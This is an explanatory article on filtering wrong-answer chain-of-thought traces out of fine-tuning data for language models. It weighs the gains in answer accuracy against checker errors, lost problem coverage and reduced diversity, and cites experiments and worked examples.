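# Filtering incorrect chain-of-thought responses from fine-tuning data: answer accuracy against lost diversity

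## How reasoning data is generated, checked and filtered

Correctness filtering means discarding every worked solution that ends in a wrong answer before training a language model on the rest. Developers use it when they teach a model to reason by example. The examples usually come from another language model, which makes mistakes, and a program can catch many of these mistakes by comparing final answers with an answer key. Filtering also makes the dataset smaller and shifts it towards problems that the generating model already solves reliably, and developers disagree about whether the gain in accuracy justifies these effects.

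### Traces, teachers and students

A *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text a model writes, up to and including its final answer. In one problem from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, a babysitter earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan et al., 2023) includes several model-written traces for this problem. In one, the model divides 12 by 60 to get $0.20 a minute and multiplies by 50. In another, it converts 50 minutes to 0.8333 of an hour and multiplies by 12. Both reach $10, so both would pass a check against the answer key. A trace that ended at $600 would fail, even if its first steps were sensible.

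The *teacher* is the model that writes the traces, and the *student* is the model that trains on them. The teacher is often much larger, but a model can also be its own teacher and train on its better attempts.

The student learns by *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), a further round of training on pairs of prompts and example responses, after the model has already picked up general language ability from a very large body of text. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and in SFT the student learns to predict each token of the example response from the tokens before it. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, write a response as $y = [r; a]$, the reasoning followed by the final answer. For a problem $x$ and a response $y$, the quantity that training pushes down is

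$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the student, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the $t$-th token after seeing the problem and all earlier tokens. A token to which the student gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6.

This formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so training on a wrong trace makes the student more likely to produce its tokens, just as training on a right one does. The final answer is also a tiny part of the sum, because a trace may run to thousands of tokens and the answer takes up only a handful. In plain SFT, developers can therefore make correctness matter only through their choice of data.

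### From problem to training example

*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls it "a standard recipe" to sample traces, keep those with the correct final answer and fine-tune on them. Rastogi, Dharashivkar and Varma (2025) document these steps unusually fully in *Aryabhata*, a small project that built a 7-billion-parameter model for the mathematics part of India's Joint Entrance Examination.

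They first collected about 250,000 raw questions, then removed any that needed a diagram, were not in English or made no sense without their multiple-choice options. About 130,000 remained, each with a known answer.

Rastogi and colleagues next sampled four traces per question from a merger of three existing mathematics models. The merged model also served as the student. Language models choose tokens with some randomness, so the same teacher can produce a different solution on each attempt. *Closing the Data Loop* (2026) uses five traces per question, and Yuan and colleagues sampled a hundred.

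The *answer check* then labels each trace correct or wrong. For mathematics, a program usually extracts the final answer, which the teacher has been prompted to put in a box, and compares it with the reference. The comparison has to be symbolic, because one half and 0.5 are the same answer; *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) describes such a check. Rastogi and colleagues tried a direct or symbolic match, then a match of the option letter, and if both failed they used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge whether the two answers agreed. For computer code, the usual check is unit tests, which run the program on known inputs. *Closing the Data Loop* uses a model trained for verification, which takes the problem, response and reference answer and returns 1 or 0.

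The *correctness filter* keeps the traces that pass. Developers also call it rejection sampling. The *pass rate* of a problem is the share of its sampled traces that survive. Rastogi and colleagues report how their questions divided:

| Correct traces out of 4 | Questions | Share of all correct traces | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31,470 | none | Reinforcement learning only |
| 1 | 9,647 | 2.9% | SFT |
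| 2 | 9,066 | 5.4% | SFT |
| 3 | 12,643 | 11.3% | SFT |
| 4 | 67,247 | 80.4% | One tenth sampled for SFT |

Almost a quarter of the questions had no correct trace, so the developers left them out of the SFT data. They kept these questions for a later stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems itself and receives a reward for correct answers. Questions that the teacher solved in all four attempts supplied about 80% of the correct traces, and would have made up the same share of the training data if the developers had kept every correct trace. They took a tenth of that group instead, and ordered the training from easy questions to hard.

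### What the filter does to the training target

A little algebra makes the effect exact. Write $p_T(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the teacher produces trace $y$ on problem $x$, and $p_S(y \mid x)$ for the student's probability of the same trace. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, treat SFT on teacher samples as an attempt to match the first distribution with the second. They start from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and drop the part that depends only on the teacher. What remains is

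$$-\sum_{y} p_T(y \mid x)\,\log p_S(y \mid x).$$

Summing over every possible response is infeasible, so developers sample a response $\hat y$ from the teacher and minimise $-\log p_S(\hat y \mid x)$, which is the SFT loss. Without a filter, the student is therefore trained to imitate the teacher's behaviour, including its mistakes.

Now let $c(x,y)$ equal 1 if a trace passes the answer check and 0 if it fails. The teacher's true pass rate on the problem is $\rho(x) = \sum_y p_T(y \mid x)\,c(x,y)$, and the filter replaces the target with

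$$p_T^{+}(y \mid x) = \frac{p_T(y \mid x)\,c(x,y)}{\rho(x)}.$$

The filtered target is the teacher's distribution restricted to correct traces and rescaled so that the probabilities for each problem sum to one. The relative proportions of correct traces don't change, so if the teacher's correct traces use the per-minute method three times as often as the fraction-of-an-hour method, the filtered target keeps that ratio.

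The divergence between the filtered target and the teacher is $-\log \rho(x)$, where $\rho(x)$ is the teacher's pass rate on problem $x$. It is about 0.1 at a pass rate of 90%, a negligible change, and 2.3 at 10%. At a pass rate of zero the filtered target does not exist, because the teacher gives no passing responses to scale up. Filtering therefore changes the target distribution most on hard problems.

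Filtering also changes the balance between problems, which the formula doesn't show because it treats each problem separately. A developer who samples $N$ traces per problem and keeps all that pass ends up with about $N\rho(x)$ examples for problem $x$, nine times as many at a 90% pass rate as at 10%. The probability that a problem loses all its traces is $(1-\rho(x))^N$. For a 10% pass rate, this is 66% with four samples but almost zero with a hundred, so the number of samples also affects which problems remain in the data.

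Whether all this counts as damage depends on the purpose of training. Yan and colleagues want the student to inherit the teacher's full range of behaviour, and they criticise other projects for concentrating on filtering rules and losing sight of that aim. If the goal is instead a higher rate of right answers, as it was when the method began, the teacher's mistakes are not part of the goal, and filtering is how the training data comes to reflect it.

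### STaR and rejection sampling fine-tuning

In *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried to teach a model to reason without paying people to write out the reasoning. They gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, a handful of worked examples and had it attempt every problem in a training set. They kept the attempts that reached the right answer and fine-tuned the original model on them. The improved model then attempted the problems again, and they repeated the cycle until results stopped improving. They based the filter on the stated assumption that reasoning that leads to a correct answer is better than reasoning that leads to a wrong one.

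They also gave it a formal reading. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the direction that raises the model's expected reward $J$ is

$$\nabla J = \sum_x \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,c(x,y)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big],$$

and the factor $c(x,y)$ deletes every wrong trace. This is the correctness filter written as reinforcement learning, which STaR's fine-tuning only approximates. There is no division by $\rho(x)$ here, so problems with a low pass rate pull weakly on the model and unsolved ones do not pull at all.

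Zelikman and colleagues found that the STaR loop eventually stopped solving new problems, because it drew no training signal from the ones it failed. They therefore showed the model the correct answer to each failed problem and had it write a justification, a step that Lee and colleagues have since found harmful in stronger models. On CommonsenseQA, a five-way multiple-choice test, STaR scored 72.5% with this step and 68.8% without it, against 60.0% for the same model fine-tuned to give answers directly. On GSM8K the scores were 10.7%, 10.1% and 5.8%, in the same order, and even with the extra step only 28.7% of the training problems ever contributed an example. These comparisons show that training on correct reasoning works better than training on answers alone. They do not isolate the effect of the filter, because neither benchmark had a baseline trained on all the reasoning, both correct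 and incorrect.

Yuan and colleagues turned the idea into a single pass, which they named rejection sampling fine-tuning. They first fine-tuned a model on the 7,473 GSM8K training problems with their human-written solutions, then had it write 100 traces for each problem. They dropped traces with a wrong answer and used a Python program to find and drop those with a faulty calculation. From the rest, they kept one trace for each distinct list of equations. When two traces had the same list, they chose the one whose wording differed more from the traces already selected. They then added the selected traces to the human solutions and fine-tuned the original base model on the combined set.

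| Student | Accuracy, human solutions only | Accuracy with filtered traces | Correct traces per problem | Distinct traces per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 35.9% | 41.7% | 53.3 | 5.25 |
| LLaMA-13B | 43.0% | 49.1% | 62.5 | 5.26 |
| LLaMA-33B | 54.6% | 54.5% | 88.7 | 2.78 |

The 33B model had by far the highest pass rate but gained nothing. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the larger model overfitting the training problems, so that its many correct traces were nearly identical.

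Two further runs support the view that gains depend on the number of distinct reasoning paths rather than the number of examples. When the team kept duplicates, the dataset grew from about 47,000 examples to about 400,000, but three of the four students scored lower and only LLaMA-7B scored higher (43.6%). When they pooled correct traces from four models of 7B and 13B size, the average problem had 12.84 distinct paths, and LLaMA-7B rose to 49.3%. The pooled run is weaker evidence because it also more than doubled the number of examples and included traces from better models than the student. Gains also shrank as students got larger, and the pooled data did not improve a 65B student.

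Yuan and colleagues define distinct paths loosely, counting 3+4 and 4+3 as different. Their measure captures *solution diversity*, the number of ways of solving one problem that the data contains. This is separate from *problem coverage*, which is the range of problems, difficulty levels and subjects that remain in the data. They expected extra paths to help less than extra problems, because a new path adds no new question. Every trace in their experiments had passed the check, so the results are evidence about variety among correct solutions, not about the effect of including wrong ones.

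### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Interest in the method surged in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that small models could learn to reason from the traces of its large model R1. Dozens of open datasets followed, many with strict answer checks. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) describes how the OpenThoughts project, an academic and industry collaboration, over three releases moved away from checking. The team used answer matching and unit tests to remove wrong mathematics and code traces from OpenThoughts-114K. OpenThoughts2-1M mixed about 600,000 verified examples with 200,000 unverified ones. For OpenThoughts3-1.2M, the team tried many answer filters, but none gave a significant improvement.

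Other developers still filter their traces despite that result. *Closing the Data Loop*, from January 2026, keeps only the 459,600 traces that its verifier accepts. Tang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *ReThinker*, use a strong judge model to discard every trace with a wrong answer, so that the student does not inherit "erroneous reasoning or hallucinated solutions". For Tencent's *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a model for robots and other physical agents, a critic model must also approve the reasoning, and the pipeline favours questions on which the retained traces agree with one another. About a million traces passed. Like the answer check, the preference for agreement shifts the data towards easy questions, whereas Rastogi and colleagues thinned out the questions their teacher always solved. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) also describes a filter on the quality of both the reasoning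 and the final answer.

In the same year, by contrast, Yan and colleagues listed no check on whether answers were correct when they filtered the training data for DASD-4B-Thinking, a 4-billion-parameter model. They removed responses that were too long, badly structured or repetitive. Trained on 448,000 examples, the model scored 83.3% on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, slightly ahead of the 81.3% of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a strong model of the same size. They also changed several other parts of the method and did not train a version on answer-checked data for comparison, so the result shows that a good model can be trained on unchecked data, but not whether checking would have helped. Part of their data also consists of open-ended instructions, which cannot have an answer key.

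*Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026) reports fine-tuning two models on 599 and 387 examples regardless of whether the answers were correct, because the goal was to teach a style of thinking, not facts.

### What an experiment has to hold fixed

The question of whether filtering helps is imprecise because the filter changes the correctness, number and mix of the examples at once. In the data of Rastogi and colleagues, it would cut about 520,000 sampled traces to 335,000. Two thirds of the rejected traces belong to questions that the filter would remove entirely.

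A student model trained only on the filtered data sees fewer examples than one trained on all of it, and that alone can lower its score. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, LLaMA-7B reached 35.9% on GSM8K when trained on the full set of human solutions and 30.9% when trained on half of it. The student trained on filtered data could therefore score lower even if the filter improved the data.

An experimenter can refill the filtered set to match the size of the unfiltered one, but this changes its contents. Adding more correct traces for the surviving problems raises solution diversity and skews the data further towards easy problems, while adding new problems changes which problems the set covers. In their OpenThoughts3 experiments, Guha and colleagues used 31,600 examples for every strategy and the same student model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This controls for dataset size, but the mix of examples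 can still vary between strategies.

An experiment could isolate the effect of correctness by pairing a correct trace with an incorrect trace for the same question, then training one student on the correct traces and another on the incorrect ones. Such pairs exist only for questions that the teacher answers correctly in some samples and incorrectly in others. With four samples per question, this was true of 31,356 of the 130,000 questions in the examination data, about a quarter. Another quarter had no correct trace, and the filter changes the training data most for these questions.

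## Mistakes of the answer check and flaws it cannot see

A correctness filter repeats every mistake its answer check makes. The check can reject a trace whose final answer is right (a *false rejection*) or accept one whose final answer is wrong (a *false acceptance*). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors and notes that their number also depends on the developer's goal. If the goal is valid reasoning, a trace that reaches the right answer through faulty steps is also a false acceptance, and comparing final answers cannot detect it.

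### Right answers that the check rejects

Programs that compare answers by fixed rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In mathematics, according to Gupta and Joshi, at least 99% of the answers these programs accept are correct, but the programs reject 7% to 14% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65%.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, measured false rejections on more than 250,000 mathematics problems. They sampled four responses per problem and checked them with the widely used Prime Verifier, which rejected 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer. Two language models then re-read the rejected responses, and both judged 87,000 of them, or 38.5%, to be right. The researchers read 200 of these 87,000 by hand and found one mistake. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected responses, not of all right answers. If someone used this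 checker to collect wrong-answer traces, more than a third of the traces would have right answers.

The most common cause was ordinary language in the response or the reference answer, followed by formatting, such as a missing space, and then notation, such as an interval where the reference has an inequality. The check can also make mistakes earlier, when it extracts the final answer from the text. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) applies three extraction rules to the same outputs. A rule that looked for a marked answer line counted 1,159 right answers, and a rule that took the last number counted 1,192. A looser pattern rule counted only 720, because it often picked up intermediate arithmetic. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that parsing the reference answer directly could change the mathematical expression, so the answer was put in a box first.

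The reference answer is sometimes wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an error rate of 11% for the reference solutions in HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. When the reference is wrong, the check rejects every correct trace for that problem and accepts any trace that makes the same mistake.

Length limits cause further losses. Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, first capped their teacher's reasoning at 128 tokens, and it finished within the cap on 70% of GSM8K problems. When they raised the cap to 2,048 tokens, it finished on 99%, and its accuracy rose from 42.4% to 47.7%. The short cap had therefore removed about a ninth of the right answers the teacher gave under the longer one, and a filter would have counted those losses as reasoning errors.

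False rejections also cluster on particular problems. If the reference answer is a phrase or an unusual expression, the checker may reject every correct trace for that problem, and the problem drops out of the data even though the teacher can solve it. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that works without reference answers. It rejected 49.0% of correct responses on the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% on the easiest quarter.

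### How the error rates change what the filter keeps

Unit tests and judge models tend to make the opposite mistake and accept wrong answers. Unit tests cover only the inputs their writers thought to include, so wrong programs can pass. Gupta and Joshi compared a rule-based checker with a language model acting as judge on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while the judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Judges vary a great deal, and one specialised model accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

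Suppose a teacher writes 1,000 traces for ordinary problems and gets 60% right, then writes 1,000 for hard problems and gets 10% right. With the MATH-500 error rates, the two checks sort the traces like this:

| Traces | Number | Rule checker keeps / discards | Judge model keeps / discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary problems, right answer | 600 | 538 / 62 | 503 / 97 |
| Ordinary problems, wrong answer | 400 | 0 / 400 | 134 / 266 |
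| Hard problems, right answer | 100 | 90 / 10 | 84 / 16 |
| Hard problems, wrong answer | 900 | 0 / 900 | 302 / 598 |

The rule checker loses about a tenth of the good traces and lets nothing bad through. Of the traces that the judge keeps, 21% are wrong on ordinary problems and 78% on hard ones, although its error rates are the same in both cases. On hard problems there are simply more wrong traces to let through. If a share $q$ of the traces is right, the check accepts wrong answers at rate $\alpha$ and it rejects right ones at rate $\beta$, then the share of wrong traces in the filtered data is

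$$\frac{(1-q)\,\alpha}{q\,(1-\beta) + (1-q)\,\alpha}.$$

With $\beta$ at 10.4%, a check that accepts only 1% of wrong answers still leaves 0.7% of the traces in the ordinary set wrong, and 9% in the hard set.

The judge's errors also let in problems that the teacher cannot solve, which the filter is meant to leave out. With four samples per problem and $\alpha$ at 33.6%, at least one wrong trace would get through for 81% of these problems if the judge's errors were independent. Errors on the same problem tend to coincide, so the real figure would be lower.

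Many developers combine the two methods, as Rastogi and colleagues did, by sending a judge only the traces that fail the rules. In the ordinary set above, this would recover 52 of the 62 good traces that the rule checker discarded, but it would also admit the 134 bad traces. Rastogi's judge only had to compare two short answers, so its error rate was probably lower than the one in this example.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

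Even a check that read every answer correctly would pass lucky guesses. On a question with five options, a random guess is right one time in five. Errors can also cancel. In the babysitter problem, a trace might compute 12 × 50 as 500, then divide by 50 instead of 60 and arrive at the correct $10. The program that Yuan and colleagues used to find faulty calculations would flag the multiplication but not the division, because 500 divided by 50 is 10.

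Ho and colleagues were among the first to count such cases. Their teacher was a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, and they used it on Date Understanding, a multiple-choice test about calendar dates. It gave the right answer on 170 of the 258 training questions. The researchers then read the reasoning and found that 28% of these traces contained wrong or misleading steps, which left 123 sound ones. They trained students on three versions of the data:

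| Training data | Student with 1.3B parameters | Student with 6.7B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| All 170 traces with a right answer | 38.7% | 60.4% |
| The 123 traces with sound reasoning | 28.8% | 55.0% |
| 123 traces drawn at random from the 170 | 18.9% | 50.5% |

The stricter human filter made the students worse when it left them fewer examples, and better when the number of examples was equal. Ho and colleagues report a loss of 5 to 11 points and a gain of 5 to 8 points, but the scores in the table give losses of 5.4 and 9.9 points and gains of 4.5 and 9.9. The test had only 111 questions, so each of these differences amounts to between 5 and 11 questions. An even smaller student, with 0.3 billion parameters, scored 17.1% in all three cases, about what guessing would give.

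Stricter filtering improved the quality of the traces but left fewer of them, and at this scale quantity mattered more. A trace with a bad step was still useful to a student that had seen fewer than 200 examples. When Ho and colleagues instead sampled eight traces per question and filtered by answer alone, the larger student reached 83.8%, a much bigger gain than any human filtering produced. Quantity may not matter more in datasets of half a million traces, where losing a quarter of the examples does much less harm.

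### Better answers with worse steps

Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, examined the reasoning a student model produces after training on traces selected by their answers. The questions were in the style of the US medical licensing exam, where the answer is a single letter but the reasoning contains many separate medical claims. The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, supplied two traces with the right answer for each of 10,178 questions, and the student was Qwen3-8B.

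The training raised the student's accuracy on 1,273 test questions from 74.7% to 84.1%, measured by majority vote over 64 sampled answers. But the share of its reasoning steps judged faulty also rose, from 30.6% to 50.3%, compared with 17.3% for the teacher's steps. To measure this, Jiang and colleagues gave another language model, Kimi-K2.6, one step at a time, with the question and the answer key, and told it to ignore tone and judge only the facts. In one example, the student chose the right option both before and after training, but the trained version confused the kidney's ability to dilute urine with its ability to concentrate it.

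The exact percentages depend on the judge, but the increase appeared with every judge. With a more lenient one, the rise was from 9.7% to 17.3%. Two clinical experts also labelled 450 steps without knowing which model wrote them, and both found an increase of about 13 points.

The researchers sorted the steps by their role in the argument. The error rate rose from 31.1% to 61.8% in steps that propose or weigh a diagnosis, and by 15.6 to 20.4 points in the other types (ruling out an option, correcting an earlier step, stating a fact, drawing the conclusion). The larger increase in diagnosis steps is less certain than the overall increase, because a judge that can see the answer key may mark down a reasonable diagnosis that is not the answer. With the key hidden, on 500 questions, the error rate in diagnosis steps rose only from 33.2% to 43.3%, and the increase within questions was not statistically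 significant. The overall rate still rose from 28.8% to 46.2%.

An answer filter would not have removed the faulty traces. On the 784 questions that the student answered correctly both before and after training, faulty steps rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. A developer who used the trained student as the next teacher and kept only its correct answers would pass these errors on.

Accuracy could rise despite this because choosing the right option is much easier than getting every claim right. Training turned 159 wrong majority votes into right ones and 40 right ones into wrong ones. In 123 of the 159 cases, the right option was already the untrained student's second most frequent answer.

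The effect has limits, as the researchers' tests of other students and subjects show:

| Student and subject | Right answers, before → after | Faulty steps, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, medicine | 71.6% → 74.4% | 29.7% → 49.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, medicine | 81.8% → 84.2% | 22.8% → 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | 66.8% → 73.6% | 31.2% → 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B, medicine | 48.6% → 67.6% | 56.5% → 49.1% |
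| Qwen3-8B, grade-school mathematics | 92.4% → 92.6% | 6.7% → 11.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, grade-school science | 92.6% → 94.6% | 9.2% → 8.6% |

Mistral-7B knew so little medicine that the teacher's traces improved both its answers and its reasoning steps. On the science questions, the explanations were short and closely tied to the answer. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the danger is greatest where a short answer gives little information about a long explanation, and where the student can copy an expert's style without having the expert's knowledge.

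The audit did not include a student trained on unfiltered traces, so its results cannot show whether the filter helped or hurt. About a quarter of the increase came from the 4.3% of training traces that the teacher wrote while it could see the correct answer.

### The same problems and different teachers

Two sets of traces can have equally correct answers and still teach a student different amounts. Tian, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal*, gave three teachers the same 1.89 million queries. Each teacher retried until its response scored at least 0.9 on an automatic check, and a separate copy of the Qwen2.5-32B base model was then trained on each teacher's responses. On AIME 2024, the student of AM-Thinking-v1 scored 84.3%, that of Qwen3-235B-A22B 79.4% and that of DeepSeek-R1 70.9%. On AIME 2025, the students scored 72.2%, 62.2% and 52.8%, in the same order.

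AM-Thinking-v1 is the researchers' own model, so some caution is warranted. The check was also looser than "verified" suggests. Mathematics answers went through a symbolic comparison and then a small judge model, but about 42% of the examples were general conversation, which a reward model scored for quality.

Tian and colleagues attribute the ranking to how easy the traces were to learn. The winning teacher's traces had the lowest perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, and its student had the lowest training loss. This explanation doesn't fit even their own three teachers very well, since DeepSeek-R1's traces had slightly lower perplexity than Qwen3's (2.9 against 3.0), but DeepSeek-R1's student did worse on three of the four tests.

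Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, found the opposite relationship. They collected traces from DeepSeek-R1-0528 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on the same 500,000 or so mathematics problems, and used a rule-based check to confirm that every trace ended in the right answer. The loss settled at 0.2 to 0.3 on the DeepSeek traces and at about 0.6 on the gpt-oss traces, but all four student models did better with gpt-oss. Averaged over five mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-32B scored 76.3% with gpt-oss traces and 71.5% with DeepSeek traces. The corresponding scores were 62.7% and 57.4% for Qwen3-8B, and 50.5% and 29.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. Longer training and longer answers at test time didn't close the gap.

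The loss was misleading because it is an average over tokens. The DeepSeek traces contained a larger share of routine tokens that the student could predict almost perfectly, such as the result of a simple sum, which lowered the average. On words that signal a turn in the argument ("Perhaps", "Thus"), the student's loss was similar for both teachers.

Li and colleagues think the more important difference is in how the teachers explore. In the DeepSeek traces, 33.3% of steps proposed a new idea and 62.0% continued an existing one, compared with 22.5% and 74.6% for gpt-oss. Students copied the habit of proposing new ideas and used much of their output on ideas they never followed up.

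To test this, the team took DeepSeek traces that had passed the answer check and dropped those with the highest share of steps containing words such as "Alternatively". Qwen3-8B scored 59.6% when trained on the half with the lowest share of such steps, 57.4% on the full set and 56.2% on the half with the highest share. Length doesn't explain the gain, since dropping the longest 20% of traces lowered the score to 54.5%. With this much data, discarding half of the correct traces could improve the score, unlike in the small experiment by Ho and colleagues. But training on the better half closed less than half of the gap to gpt-oss, so branching is probably only part of the difference between the teachers.

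### Text after the answer is reached

A trace can also be flawed because it continues after reaching a well-supported answer. Reasoning models often do this, checking the answer again or starting over. The SFT loss counts this extra text like any other, so the student learns to do the same.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces*, tested whether unnecessary sentences after a trace's conclusion affect the students trained on it. They took 4,780 traces with correct answers, written by two teacher models, and had a language model mark the sentences after the conclusion that could be removed. The language model could only delete these sentences, so the earlier reasoning and the final answer stayed the same. The team then trained student models on the original and the shortened traces and averaged their scores on three mathematics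 tests.

The weaker student, LLaMA3.2-3B-Instruct, improved from 36.3% to 45.7% with one teacher's traces and from 41.1% to 49.8% with the other's. Its answers also became much shorter, falling from an average of 3,479 tokens to 1,906 with the first teacher's traces. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a stronger student, gained only about two points. Most of that gain came from AMC23, a test of 40 competition questions, where the largest improvement was three questions.

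Shorter traces alone do not explain the improvement. When He and colleagues cut the same average amount of text from the end of the reasoning, whether or not it had reached its conclusion, the weaker student scored 29.0%, well below the 41.1% it reached on uncut traces. The random cuts presumably removed steps that the answer depended on. The researchers also trained a small model to predict the editor's cuts, and the weaker student did nearly as well with these predicted cuts as with the editor's own. In one of the two runs with the stronger student, however, the predicted cuts led to a score a point below that for uncut traces. The researchers note that the editor's cuts reflect one model's judgment of where the useful reasoning ends.

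Some developers now ask for more than a single verdict on each trace. The judge's form in *Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) has separate fields for the final answer, errors before it, invalid reasoning that still ends correctly, and text that degenerates afterwards. One possible verdict is "correct but unreliable". Filling in such a form requires a model to judge individual steps, which is harder than comparing two answers. In the medical audit, two of the judge models agreed only moderately on the same steps, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

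## What the filter removes: hard problems, long traces and subjects

Developers who object to correctness filtering usually say that it reduces diversity. They use "diversity" for three properties of a dataset, and the filter affects each one differently.

Developers measure *problem coverage* by counting the original problems that still have at least one trace after filtering, and by checking how the remaining traces divide among difficulty levels or subjects. The difficulty labels come from human graders or from the teacher model's failure rate on each problem.

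To measure *solution diversity* within a single problem, Yuan and colleagues counted distinct lists of equations. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2026) lists other measures: overlap between short word sequences, similarity between embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text), and a judge model's rating of whether two solutions use the same strategy. Two traces can use the same method in different words, so the first two measures can overstate diversity. Gurung and colleagues instead train a model on the data and measure its pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. A model that keeps repeating one approach gains little from extra attempts, but pass@k also rises when a model gets better at its one approach.

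*Variety of reasoning behaviour* is the mix of step types within the traces, such as proposing ideas, checking results and backtracking. Researchers sort the steps by type, find the share $p_k$ of each type, and compute the entropy $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$. The entropy is zero if every step is of the same type and highest if all types are equally common. The spread of trace lengths is a cruder indicator.

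### How the filter reweights problems

Suppose that problem $i$ supplies a share $q_i$ of the sampled traces and has pass rate $\rho_i$. On average, its share after filtering is

$$q_i' = \frac{q_i\,\rho_i}{\sum_j q_j\,\rho_j} = q_i \cdot \frac{\rho_i}{\bar\rho},$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the pass rate over all sampled traces. This is Bayes' rule, because the new share is the probability that a trace came from problem $i$, given that it passed. Problems with an above-average pass rate gain share and the others lose it. If the developer samples every problem equally often, each problem's share of the filtered data is proportional to its pass rate.

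Take three problems with 16 samples each:

| Pass rate | Expected traces kept | Share before | Share after | Chance that no trace survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 14.4 | 33% | 62% | almost 0 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 33% | 34% | almost 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 33% | 3% | $0.95^{16}$, about 44% |

More sampling fixes only part of this. With 90 samples per problem, the chance of losing the hardest one falls below 1%, but its expected share is still 3%. Keeping at most one correct trace per problem brings the shares closer together, to about 39%, 39% and 22% with 16 samples. The hardest problem's share is still lower because it often has no correct trace. Keeping only one trace also discards every alternative solution to the easier problems.

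The hardest problem also loses solution diversity, which requires at least two correct traces. It has only a 19% chance of ending up with that many. Gurung and colleagues studied similar problems, which Qwen3-4B solved at most twice in 64 attempts. Training the model on its own correct solutions from four independent attempts per problem raised its average pass@8 on hard problems in two other coding benchmarks from 0.9% to 1.1%. With 64 attempts per problem, it reached 1.8%. The researchers then asked the model to list several approaches and write a solution for each. Training on the correct solutions from four such attempts gave 7.6%, and even training on the wrong ones gave 5.4%. The model also solved more problems this way than with independent sampling, so part of the gain probably comes from covering more problems.

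The same formula applies to subjects. Suppose a developer samples 1,000 mathematics traces and 1,000 code traces, and the teacher's pass rates are 0.8 and 0.4. The filter keeps 800 mathematics traces and 400 code traces, so the even mix becomes two to one, and the student may learn less about code.

Errors in the answer check shift the balance between subjects further, since rule-based programs reject far more correct answers in science than in mathematics. If the teacher gets 80% of science questions right and the program rejects half of those correct answers, 40% of the science traces pass, the same rate as for code in the example. Science then loses half its weight relative to mathematics, even though the teacher is equally good at both.

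### Hard problems in real datasets

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DART-Math*, looked for this skew in MetaMathQA, a popular dataset of model-written solutions. They examined the part built from MATH, a set of competition problems that people have graded for difficulty from level 1 to level 5. Level 5 is the largest group in the original training set, but rejection sampling produced no correct solution for 51.1% of its problems, and only 10.5% of the generated solutions were for level 5 problems.

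DeepSeek-R1's results on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, suggest a similar skew in code. *OpenCodeReasoning* (Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model solves 98.5% of the easy problems, 79.8% of the medium ones and 37.4% of the hard ones. At these rates, filtering out incorrect responses would turn an even mix of the three levels into 46% easy, 37% medium and 17% hard.

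The skew toward easy problems persists when a model trains repeatedly on its own correct answers, as in STaR. In an example from *AdaSTaR* (2025), the loop trained on hard problems once or twice and on easy ones 10 to 13 times. A stronger model leaves fewer problems without a correct solution, but some remain. In *Better, Faster*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) sampled ten solutions to each of about 8,300 medical exam questions from Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest of their three models, and more than 500 questions still had no correct solution. For one teacher in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026), the correct-only dataset already covered all 768 problems that the teacher could solve unaided, so it could not grow to cover more.

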